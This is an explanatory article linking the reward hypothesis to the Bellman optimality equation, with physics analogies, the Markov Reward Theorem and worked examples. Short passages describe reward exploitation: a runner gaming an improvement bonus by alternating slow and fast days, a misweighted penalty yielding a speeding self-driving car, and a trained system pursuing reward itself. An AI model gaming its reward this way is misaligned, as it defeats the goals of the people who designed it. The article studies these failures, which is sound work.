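# The reward hypothesis and the derivation of the Bellman optimality equation from stationary paths

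## States, rewards, values and stationary paths

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn what to do by acting and receiving rewards. An agent is any decision-maker, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, and a reward is a single number it receives at each step. Most of the field relies on two ideas. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is a condition that the best achievable expected sum must satisfy in every situation the agent might face.

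Physicists describe the path of a light ray or a moving particle using a total that accumulates along the path. The real path is one where small changes to it leave the total unchanged to first order. Guo and Schölkopf (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, derive the Bellman equation by the same kind of search. They do not claim the derivation as new, since it is textbook material in control theory, the older engineering field of steering systems. Control theory and reinforcement learning overlap heavily, and Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lists value functions and Bellman recursions among their common foundations.

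### Decisions in steps

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and not on how the agent got there. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this assumption does not limit the model in principle, because the state can always be defined to include the past, though it may then become unmanageably large. A reward is Markov in the same sense when it depends only on the latest transition.

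A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Following a policy from some starting state produces a path of states and actions with a reward at each step. The return from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Nearly everything that follows uses the last form, which expresses a return as one reward plus a scaled version of the return from the next step.

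The discount factor γ keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite when the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. It also gives more weight to earlier rewards, and can be interpreted as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends at the next step. Murphy's example is a column of three cells with an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit pays a reward of 1. With γ = 1, moving up from the middle cell is worth the same as moving down, because the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up 0.729, so the agent has a reason to go straight to the bottom exit.

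The value of a policy in a state is the expected return from following it. The value function V(s), with no policy named, is the best expected return that any policy can obtain from s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. After any first action, the agent faces a new problem that starts in s′, and the most it can expect from there is V(s′), whatever happened before. So the best first action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V(s′).

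If the process stops after n steps, the sum is finite without discounting, but the value now depends on the step k as well as on the state. With h(s) for a final reward, the finite-horizon form is

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + E Vₖ₊₁(s′) ], with Vₙ(s) = h(s)

Suppose a machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine gives a reward of 9, and the machine is equally likely to be good or worn at the next step. The owner can run a worn machine, which gives a reward of 2 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which gives a reward of −5 and makes it good at the next step. There are three steps, with no discounting and no final reward. We compute the values backwards from the last step, and the value of each state is the largest value among its actions.

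| Step | Good: run | Worn: run | Worn: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (last) | 9 | 2 | −5 |
| 1 | 9 + ½(9) + ½(2) = 14.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | −5 + 9 = 4 |
| 0 | 9 + ½(14.5) + ½(4) = 18.25 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −5 + 14.5 = 9.5 |

At the last step, a repair wastes money. One step earlier, the two actions tie, so there is more than one optimal policy, all with the same value. At step 0, the repair is clearly better. The best action for a worn machine therefore depends on how much time remains.

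Now remove the deadline and set γ = 0.8. The future looks the same from every step, so the value depends on the state alone. Write x for V(good) and y for V(worn), and guess that repair is the better action:

x = 9 + 0.8(½x + ½y)
y = −5 + 0.8x

The solution is x = 25 and y = 15. The guess must also satisfy the maximum in the Bellman equation. It does, because running the worn machine for one step and then behaving optimally is worth 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 14, which is less than 15. The opposite guess, running a worn machine for ever, fails. It makes a worn machine worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and a good machine worth about 21.7. A repair would then be worth about 12.3, so 10 would not be the maximum.

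For a problem like this one, with finitely many states and γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. When the right-hand side is applied to two different guesses for V, the largest gap between them, over all states, becomes at most γ times what it was. Two solutions would come out unchanged, so the gap between them must be zero. For the same reason, V can be calculated by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which Murphy calls value iteration. With a starting guess of zero in both states of the machine problem, the largest error falls from 25 to 16 and then to 11.6. Once V is known, choosing a maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy.

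### Paths of light and particles

Fermat's principle, in its original form, states that light travelling between two points takes the route of least time. Fowler, in *Fermat’s Principle of Least Time*, shows that it agrees with Snell's law, the law of refraction. A ray passes from air, where its speed is c, into glass, where its speed is v, at angles θ₁ and θ₂ to the perpendicular. Shift the crossing point a small distance d along the surface. The stretch in air grows by d sin θ₁ and the stretch in glass shrinks by d sin θ₂, so the travel time changes by

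d (sin θ₁/c − sin θ₂/v)

Snell's law states that sin θ₁/sin θ₂ = c/v, and at those angles this first-order change is zero. The law also follows from the principle. If the route is the quickest, the first-order change must be zero, because otherwise a shift one way or the other would save time, so the two sines must be in the ratio c/v. Fowler borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's example of a lifeguard who runs three times as fast as he swims. The lifeguard's quickest way to a swimmer is a bent line that covers extra distance on the sand.

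The derivation used only the fact that the first-order change is zero. For example, if a lamp and an eye are each one metre above a flat mirror and two metres apart, the ray between them bounces at the midpoint and covers about 2.83 metres. Moving the bounce point by 10 centimetres lengthens the path by 3.5 millimetres. Moving it by 1 centimetre, a tenth as far, lengthens the path by only 0.035 millimetres, a hundredth as much.

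A path with this property is stationary, and it need not be the quickest. Fowler's example is a mirror in the shape of an ellipse with a lamp at one focus. Every ray that bounces once travels the same distance to the other focus, so all of these paths take the same time and are stationary. If the mirror curves more tightly than the ellipse at the point of reflection, the actual path takes longer than the paths on either side of it. Light still follows that path because it behaves as a wave. Contributions from neighbouring paths arrive in step and reinforce one another where the travel time barely varies, and they cancel elsewhere.

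Hamilton's principle is the counterpart for a moving particle. Let x(t) be the position of a particle of mass m, ẋ its velocity and U(x) its potential energy. The Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy, L = ½mẋ² − U(x), and the action integral is

S = ∫ L(x, ẋ, t) dt

between a fixed starting place and time and a fixed final place and time. The actual path makes S stationary in comparison with all nearby curves that have the same ends. These curves need not be possible motions. They may, for instance, violate the conservation of energy, as Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, point out. Other systems have other Lagrangians, and in the MIT textbook chapter *The Principle of Stationary Action* the Lagrangian holds everything specific to the system, while the procedure around it stays the same.

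To turn the principle into an equation, replace x(t) by x(t) + εη(t), where ε is a small number and η is any smooth wobble that vanishes at both ends. The first-order change in S is

ε ∫ (η ∂L/∂x + η̇ ∂L/∂ẋ) dt = ε ∫ η [ ∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) ] dt

The second form comes from integration by parts, and the end terms drop out because η is zero there. The change must vanish for every wobble, including one that differs from zero only for a brief moment anywhere along the path. So the bracket must be zero at every moment, which gives the Euler–Lagrange equation:

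d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x

This equation means that, at each instant, the sensitivity of L to velocity must change at a rate equal to the sensitivity of L to position. For the particle, the first sensitivity is the momentum mẋ and the second is the force −U′(x), so the equation is Newton's second law. The condition on the whole path reduces to a condition at each instant because S adds up contributions that each depend only on the particle's position and velocity at that moment, much as a return adds up rewards.

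Hamilton's principle requires the action to be stationary, not necessarily least, so its common name, the principle of least action, is misleading. Gray and Taylor illustrate this with great circles on a sphere. An arc shorter than half a great circle is the shortest route between its ends. An arc that extends past the point opposite its start is still stationary, but no longer the shortest. A small local kink makes it longer, whereas pulling the whole arc to one side makes it shorter. Such a path is called a saddle because it is a minimum against some alterations and a maximum against others.

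The same happens to a mass on a spring, with U = ½κx². For a motion that lasts a time T, the wobble η = sin(πt/T) changes S by

(ε²T/4)(mπ²/T² − κ)

The change has no first-order term, as the principle requires. It is positive while T is less than half the period of the oscillation and negative after that. Faster wobbles still raise S, so the longer path is a saddle. Gray and Taylor prove that the action integral has a minimum on every sufficiently short path and never a maximum, because adding tiny, rapid wiggles raises the kinetic energy and barely changes the potential energy. They also reject a maximum for light's travel time, which Guo and Schölkopf list as a possibility. The tightly curved mirror gives a maximum only among routes made of two straight pieces, because adding wiggles makes any route longer.

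*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) notes that mechanics requires only a stationary path, whereas a control problem requires a maximum. A stationary path of rewards may be the best one, a saddle, or even the worst of its neighbours, so stationarity alone is not enough for an agent that wants the largest return.

### Three words with double meanings

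"Action" means the agent's choice in reinforcement learning and the integral S in mechanics. From here on, "action" alone means the choice, and S denotes the action integral.

"Lagrangian" is more confusing, because both of its meanings appear in the same derivations. In mechanics, it is the quantity L under the integral. In constrained optimisation, it is an objective plus each constraint times a multiplier, an extra variable that enforces the constraint. Guo and Schölkopf use the word for both within a few pages. Below, "Lagrangian" refers only to L, and "Lagrange function" refers to the second quantity.

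A stationary policy does not change with time. "Always repair a worn machine" is stationary, and it is optimal in the discounted problem above. With only three steps left, no stationary policy is optimal, because the owner should repair a worn machine at the start but not at the end. The word has an unrelated meaning in "stationary path", which is a path whose total does not change to first order when the path is slightly altered.

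### From one path to every state

The Bellman equation relates the values of all states, including states that the best path never visits, while the Euler–Lagrange equation constrains a single path. The Euler–Lagrange equation also applies only if paths can vary by small amounts, which is impossible for a machine that is either good or worn. Someone must specify the rewards before using either equation. We therefore need to know what must be true of goals for a sum of rewards to represent them, and what must be true of that sum for a condition on one path to yield an equation over all states.

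## What the reward hypothesis claims

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, set out the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004. He proposed that everything people call "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward. The computer scientist Michael Littman suggested the idea and discussed it in a 2017 piece. In their talk slides, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues credit the wording to both Sutton and Littman. The sentence also appears in the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto.

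### One goal, phrase by phrase

A traveller wants to reach the airport on time, safely and cheaply. To ask whether a reward captures this goal, we first have to express the goal as a ranking. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the talk, treats "goals and purposes" as preferences between histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. So the traveller must be able to compare any two journeys, such as a cheap one that arrives late and an expensive one that arrives early, and either prefer one or be indifferent. Roads and timetables are not part of the ranking. They determine which journeys are possible, and the agent's job is to find the best of those.

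Bowling and colleagues take "well thought of" to mean that some reward ranks policies in the same order as the goal does, so the traveller need not think in numbers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Sutton and Barto's explanation that a "maximising" agent is always trying to increase its reward, whether or not it ever obtains the most possible.

"Scalar" means a single number, so safety, punctuality and money must be measured on one scale. Suppose the traveller loses 1 point for each pound spent, 200 for a missed flight and 1,000,000 for an injury. With invented probabilities, three plans compare as follows.

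| Plan | Fare | Chance of missing the flight | Chance of injury | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | £5 | 30% | 1 in a million | −5 − 60 − 1 = −66 |
| Taxi | £40 | 5% | 5 in a million | −40 − 10 − 5 = −55 |
| Speeding taxi | £40 | 1% | 20 in a million | −40 − 2 − 20 = −62 |

The ordinary taxi is best, but the traveller has had to accept that one injury is as bad as 5,000 missed flights. Many people are reluctant to accept such equivalences.

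Because the hypothesis uses the "expected value", a 5% chance of missing the flight counts exactly a twentieth as much as missing it. A traveller who dreads missing the flight can set the penalty above 200 points, but the expected value still multiplies that penalty by the probability of missing it.

"Cumulative sum" means the total builds up along the way. The fare grows with each mile, and the traveller loses the 200 points when the gate closes. The penalty for spending another pound doesn't depend on how much the traveller has already spent. For someone with a firm limit of £50, the fifty-first pound is much worse than the fiftieth, so the state would have to include the amount spent so far. The recursion Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁ depends on the total being a cumulative sum, as does Guo and Schölkopf's use of reward in place of a Lagrangian.

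### Whose goal it is

Bowling and colleagues identify two possible meanings of "received". Goals are subjective when the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, as a traveller can by reading the fare and the clock, and objective when someone outside the agent supplies the reward. Objective goals can still reflect someone's preferences. For example, a taxi company with a self-driving car has preferences about how the car should drive, and they may depend on things the car cannot detect, such as complaints that passengers make afterwards.

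In the objective case, the ranking covers histories of the designer's observations. Bowling and colleagues have the designer send the agent rewards that already include the discount, rather than sending a reward and a discount factor separately, so the agent only has to add the rewards up. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the agent receives a penalty of 10 at the third step as 8.1. Their conditions for a reward to exist then apply to the designer's preferences as they did to the agent's. Two journeys that look identical to the car may earn different rewards because the company saw something the car did not, so a reward that expresses the company's goal perfectly can still be hard for the car to predict.

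### Reward as a notation for preferences

The reward hypothesis resembles an older idea in economics, the expected utility hypothesis that a rational person facing uncertain outcomes maximises the average of a number, called utility, attached to each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences can be described this way exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. The reward hypothesis also requires the utility of a whole history to break up into rewards for its separate steps.

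Abel and colleagues write that Sutton's hypothesis was meant to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done for choice. They also compare it to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple abstract machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a definite procedure. Both connect an everyday notion to an exact one, so neither can be proved until someone defines the everyday notion exactly. Whether the reward hypothesis holds can then depend on the definition of a goal. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, count certain risk-averse and multi-objective tasks as goals and prove that no Markov reward expresses them, whereas Bowling and colleagues state the conditions that preferences must meet for such a reward to exist.

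Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe how reward relates to preference using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. The resolutions "eat out less" and "cook at home more" express nearly the same goal in different words. In reinforcement learning, rewards are the basic symbols, and they combine across time and possible outcomes into values. The meaning is the preferences between policies that these values produce.

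A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. In the discounted machine problem, where a good machine was worth 25 and a worn one 15, multiplying every reward by 10 makes them worth 250 and 150. Adding 100 to every reward makes them worth 525 and 515. Neither change affects the preferences between policies, so the owner should still repair a worn machine. Adding a constant preserves these preferences only because the process never ends. A taxi ride does end, so an extra 100 points for every minute of driving would make the longest route the best one.

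On this account, the reward hypothesis is a claim about what a notation can express, and Abel and Ho treat ease of calculation as a separate matter. A resolution to cook at home more is easier to plan around than one to eat out less, because picking a dish is easier than listing the restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards have a similar advantage, because they allow values to be calculated step by step, as the Bellman equation describes. Some other notations express more, such as temporal logic, whose formulas can require events to happen in a particular order, but a researcher may still choose reward because it makes the calculation easier.

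### Does maximising reward produce intelligence?

The similarly named reward-is-enough hypothesis is about what happens when an agent pursues a goal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that perception, language, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward. Sutton is one of the paper's four authors, who warn in a footnote against confusing the two hypotheses.

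They claim that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment requires many abilities at once, which goes further than saying that a designer could reward each ability directly, for instance by rewarding an agent for every object it identifies correctly. A squirrel that only minimises hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help or set up a company. Their main practical example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end, and discovered new opening sequences. They accept that a board game is far simpler than the natural world. They also conjecture that agents could acquire general intelligence by trial and error, but do not guarantee how quickly. McGill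 University's lecture slides on the article, *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Collecting pebbles might produce great intelligence even if some goals can't be expressed as rewards. Every goal might also have a reward that expresses it, but agents that try to maximise that reward might learn very little.

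Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept the emphasis on maximising reward but object to representing reward as a single number. They favour a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting excludes some reasonable choices. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the third route always has a weighted score of 4, while one of the others scores at least 5. No weights select the third route, even though a traveller who needs some speed and some safety would choose it.

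A different single number, the smaller of the two scores, does select it. But if speed and safety accumulate during the journey, the smaller total can't be written as a sum of per-step rewards unless the state tracks both totals. So the difficulty in this example comes from adding up rewards as much as from using one number.

The other example is a lexicographic goal, in which one objective has absolute priority and the rest only break ties. In the airport example, raising the injury penalty above 3.75 million points makes the bus the best plan. But a traveller who always puts safety first would also accept any fare or delay to reduce the risk of injury by one in a billion, and no finite penalty is large enough to produce every such choice.

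Both examples concern what a scalar can express, so they count against the reward hypothesis more than against the claim about intelligence. The biological part of the reply, which bears directly on that claim, is that animals have many drives working on different timescales. Pain, for example, needs a faster response than hunger. However, Vamplew and colleagues also describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. On their account, a process with one objective produced animals with many drives, which is at least partly what Silver and colleagues would expect.

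Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward is enough for learning, imitation and basic language use. They doubt that it accounts for how people use language to persuade someone while keeping that person's trust, but they offer no experiment that would settle this. Their most practical argument is that an agent that learns about speed and safety separately can adjust quickly when safety becomes more important, whereas an agent that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again. They also argue that relying on a scalar reward makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely in a generally intelligent system.

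### Can people write down the right reward?

A suitable reward can exist without anyone knowing what it is. Suppose the taxi company in the airport example sets the injury penalty at 500,000 points when its real preferences correspond to 1,000,000. The speeding taxi then scores −52 and the ordinary taxi −52.5, so the company gets a car that speeds, even though a reward expressing its preferences exists.

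Well-meant additions to a reward can also go wrong. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries each day to beat the previous day's time. If the runner is rewarded for improving but not penalised for slowing down, the best strategy is to run five minutes slower one day and five minutes faster the next, which earns a reward every second day without any progress. The remedy is to penalise slowing down as much as the same improvement is rewarded, so that gains and losses cancel and the total depends only on the first and last times. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved a more general result in 1999. Extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if each one equals some quantity's value after the step minus its value before.

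People can also supply the reward by judging behaviour as it happens, which Silver and colleagues recommend for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. Nobody then has to write a formula for the reward, but the judges have to be consistent and notice what matters.

### Does a trained system want reward?

The reward hypothesis does not imply that an agent enjoys reward or has any other attitude to it. In the machine problem, the optimal policy is to run a good machine and repair a worn one. A controller that stores only these two instructions behaves optimally without storing the rewards 9, 2 and −5, and it works just as well if the rewards stop arriving. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a 2023 session at which Sutton and Haas, an ethics researcher at DeepMind, discussed how reward differs from pleasure and pain.

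Vamplew and colleagues make a similar observation about evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, but an animal need not represent reproduction as a goal. It seeks food, sex and company, and reproduces as a result. By analogy, training with a reward can produce a system that pursues something that usually accompanied the reward, or one that merely has useful habits. It might also produce one that pursues the reward itself.

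Psychologists use an experiment called reward devaluation to distinguish goals from habits. Abel and Ho describe a version in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. The rat is acting on a goal if it soon stops going to the old place, and out of habit if it keeps going there. To find out whether a trained system wants reward, researchers would similarly need to separate the reward from the outcomes that used to bring it and observe which the system pursues.

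## When preferences can be written as rewards

The airport example started from penalties and derived a ranking of three plans. The Markov Reward Theorem, the main result of Bowling and colleagues, starts from a ranking instead. The ranking satisfies five axioms exactly when some Markov reward, together with a discount factor, produces it. Some later work treats the matter as closed. For example, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis "axiomatically settled" before asking whether evolution pursues goals of another kind.

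A traveller is planning a holiday and will spend each day either on the beach or in a museum. Each day is a transition, which in the theorem means one action and one observation, and a history is a finite sequence of days. The empty history, ε, means staying at home. The traveller ranks both histories and gambles over them. The notation t·h means transition t followed by history h, and t·A means t followed by the outcome of gamble A.

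### Four axioms and a utility for each history

The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness requires that the traveller can compare any two gambles, such as a certain museum day and a 30% chance of a week on the beach. Abel and colleagues point out that this already excludes anyone who thinks some goods, such as happiness and justice, cannot be compared.

Transitivity means that a traveller who prefers the beach to the museum, and the museum to staying at home, also prefers the beach to staying at home. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) gives the usual defence that other people could exploit circular preferences. A traveller with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap to a preferred plan and end up with the original plan and less money.

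Independence means that mixing the same outcome into two options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one is preferred. If the traveller prefers the beach to the museum, they must also prefer a 10% chance of the beach to a 10% chance of the museum when the other 90% means staying at home in both cases. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, justify this by imagining that a coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it landed on the shared outcome, the choice makes no difference; otherwise, the beach is better. Independence is the most disputed of the four because people violate it in some well-known experiments.

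Since the museum ranks between the beach and home, continuity requires that some gamble between a beach day and a day at home be exactly as good as a guaranteed museum day. The airport traveller who always puts safety first violates continuity, because no added chance of injury is small enough for a lower fare to offset it.

We can use break-even points to turn the ranking into numbers. Let staying at home be worth 0 and a beach day 4, where the choice of 4 just sets the unit. If a museum day is as good as a 50% chance of a beach day and otherwise staying at home, it is worth 2. For anything better than a beach day, we compare a chance of getting it with a certain beach day. Suppose an 80% chance of a two-day trip, with a beach day followed by a museum day, and otherwise staying at home is as good as a certain beach day. Then the trip is worth 4/0.8 = 5.

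Independence extends these numbers to complicated gambles. It lets the traveller replace each outcome with an equally good mixture of one very good and one very bad history, so the whole gamble is equivalent to a single mixture of those two histories, described by the probability of the good one. The utility of a gamble is therefore the average utility of its outcomes. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and the utility function u is unique once we choose its zero and unit.

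So far, time plays no part. Each history is a separate item with its own utility, just as if the traveller were ranking cars. It is still possible to extract a reward, by paying out the increase in utility after each step:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history before t. The increases always add up to the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. On the trip above, the increases are 4 for the beach and 1 for the museum. But a museum day at the start of a holiday earns 2, so this reward depends on the past. A holiday of one to ten days has 2,046 possible histories, and the four axioms allow each to have any utility. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences of this general kind and looks for a smaller state that can replace the full history.

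### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward has to give a beach day the same number wherever it occurs. Suppose the traveller has a first day t and compares two continuations, A and B. The extra condition is that the difference between A and B after t is a fixed fraction γ(t) of the difference between them now:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

An axiom about preferences can't mention differences in utility, because a traveller only ever chooses between gambles. However, we can move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t), after which the coefficients on each side are probabilities that add up to 1. With ~ for indifference, the condition becomes:

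1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Bowling and colleagues call this temporal γ-indifference. It requires every transition t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 that makes the two gambles equally good for all A and B. When γ(t) = 1, both gambles are coin tosses, and the traveller doesn't mind which of A and B comes after t and which comes straight away. When γ(t) is smaller, what comes after t matters less, so it needs a higher probability for the gambles to stay equally good.

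The Markov Reward Theorem states that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it is the ranking by expected utility for some u with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

One direction of the proof is short. The first four axioms give us u, and we can set u(ε) = 0. We define r(t) as u(t), the utility of t on its own. Applying the fifth axiom with A = h and B = ε, then multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t), gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is the equation above.

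Conversely, suppose the equation holds. Averaging over histories extends it from h to any gamble A, so u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t) for every A. Therefore u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) for any A and B, and rearranging this gives back the two equally good gambles.

In the holiday example, the beach day is worth 4, the museum day 2, and the beach followed by the museum 5. This means 5 = 4 + γ(beach) × 2, so γ(beach) = 0.5. Two beach days are therefore worth 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The fifth axiom then makes a two-thirds chance of two beach days exactly as good as one certain beach day.

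A traveller who values two beach days at 7 would rather take that gamble, and no Markov reward can represent these preferences, because a museum day after a beach day implies a discount factor of 0.5 while a second beach day implies 0.75. The preferences may still be reasonable. Perhaps the traveller takes a surfing lesson on the first day and enjoys the second more as a result. If the traveller's observations include having had a lesson, the second beach day becomes a different transition and can have its own reward.

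The equation in the theorem is the recursion that dynamic programming uses, the method of solving a problem backwards that found the best repairs for the machine. A history is worth one reward plus a scaled version of the rest, as in Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Since γ(t) is never negative, improving the rest can never make the whole worse, so an agent can look for the best continuation without looking back. If the present state also determines the probabilities of what comes next, and the best values exist, they satisfy

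V(s) = maxₐ E[ r(t) + γ(t) V(s′) ]

where t is the transition that follows from taking action a in state s. This is the Bellman optimality equation with a discount factor that can change from step to step. Anyone who accepts the five axioms has accepted the structure that makes it work.

The theorem also determines how freely the rewards can be chosen. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking, but adding a constant to each one can change it, because holidays differ in length and the constant changes the total more for longer ones.

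Bowling and colleagues first released their paper in December 2022, and the third version is dated 3 December 2026. The longest step in the deduction is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which supplies u. Li has verified this theorem with Lean 4, a program that checks every line of a proof. The rest of the deduction is the short argument above. This leaves little doubt about the deduction, so any disagreement has to be about whether real goals satisfy the axioms.

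### Finding the reward by asking questions

The theorem comes with an algorithm that constructs r and γ from answers to questions about which of two gambles is better. It needs only the empty history, each transition t on its own, and each transition done twice, t·t. The algorithm first sorts these from worst to best. For each one, it then searches for the break-even probability between the worst and the best, narrowing the range with every answer. Finally, it shifts the scale so that the empty history is worth 0, and sets

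r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

The second formula follows from the recursion, since doing t twice is worth r(t) + γ(t)r(t). With N possible action-observation pairs, the running time grows in proportion to N log N, regardless of how long the agent's histories become. This is efficient for a computer but not for a person. With 1,000 pairs, sorting the roughly 2,000 histories takes about 22,000 comparisons, and finding all the break-even points to within a thousandth takes about 20,000 more.

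The formula for γ(t) fails when r(t) = 0, because it divides zero by zero. Doing something worthless twice is worthless under every discount factor, so the answer contains no information about γ(t). This is a common case. AlphaZero's reward, for example, was 0 for every move before the end of the game. The recursion provides a remedy, which is to follow t with some history h that has a non-zero utility and use

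γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h)

Rewards close to zero are also awkward. If u(t) is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in u(t·t) shifts γ(t) by 0.1.

The algorithm assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms, without testing whether they do. Given the traveller who values two beach days at 7, it would return γ(beach) = 0.75 without warning. With that γ, the beach followed by the museum is worth 5.5, but the traveller values it at 5. Detecting the problem would require asking about mixed sequences too.

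### Discount factors that change from step to step

Many reinforcement learning problems use the same discount factor at every step. The theorem allows a different one for each transition, so a history with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is worth

r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) introduced the idea of attaching the discount factor to the transition, so that tasks that end and tasks that continue forever can be treated in the same way. Its simplest example is a row of three states with a reward of −1 per step. Moving right from the last state completes the task and returns the agent to the first state for another attempt. Setting γ = 0 on that transition and γ = 1 on all others stops later attempts from counting. Going straight through from the first state then has a value of −3, the total reward for one attempt.

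If the zero were attached to the first state instead, the agent would never finish the task. From the middle state, it could step back to the first state and cut off all later negative rewards, for a total of −1. Finishing the task would give a total of −2.

Values of γ between 0 and 1 are also useful. White simulated a taxi that loses 1 point for most steps and slightly more for turning, with the additional penalty doubled when a passenger is on board. With γ = 0 at the pick-up, the taxi minimised its turns on the way to the passenger, arrived facing the wrong way and scored −8 for the whole trip. With γ = 0.1 at the pick-up, it gave some weight to the journey after the pick-up and scored −7.7.

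Bowling and colleagues handle episodic tasks in the same way, with a zero on the transition that ends an episode. For tasks without an end, they count one policy as better than another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total is always larger. These totals may grow without limit, so the criterion also covers average reward, where researchers rank policies by long-run reward per step without discounting.

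For example, suppose one policy earns 3 at every step and another earns 10 at the first step and 2 at every later step. Their totals are equal after eight steps, and the first policy's total is higher from then on. A policy with a higher average always ends up ahead, because its lead grows with every step. If a third policy earns 5 at the first step and 3 at every later step, it has the same average as the first policy but ranks higher, because its total is always 2 higher. The criterion does not rank two policies whose totals keep overtaking each other.

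### The cliff

A varying discount factor might seem to be a mere convenience. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that some reasonable-looking preferences need one. An agent walks for ever along the side of a cliff that has a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Route | Utility |
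|---|---|
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| From the middle, jump to low at once | 80 |
| From the middle, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down at each of the first two steps | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then make both jumps | 60 |

If the discount factor is a constant γ, the rewards can be calculated from the values in the table. On the middle path, waiting one step first lowers a prospect's value from 80 to 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, waiting lowers the value from 70 to 60, so the reward must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever would therefore be worth more than staying on the high path forever, but their values in the table are 0 and 50. With γ = 0.9, for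 example, the calculated values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path.

Giving each path its own discount factor solves the problem. Suppose a step along the high path earns 25 with γ = 0.5, and a step along the middle path earns 0 with γ = 0.875. Staying on the high path forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting there for one step before the jumps is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. The values for the middle path are also correct, at 0 for staying forever and 0.875 × 80 = 70 for waiting one step.

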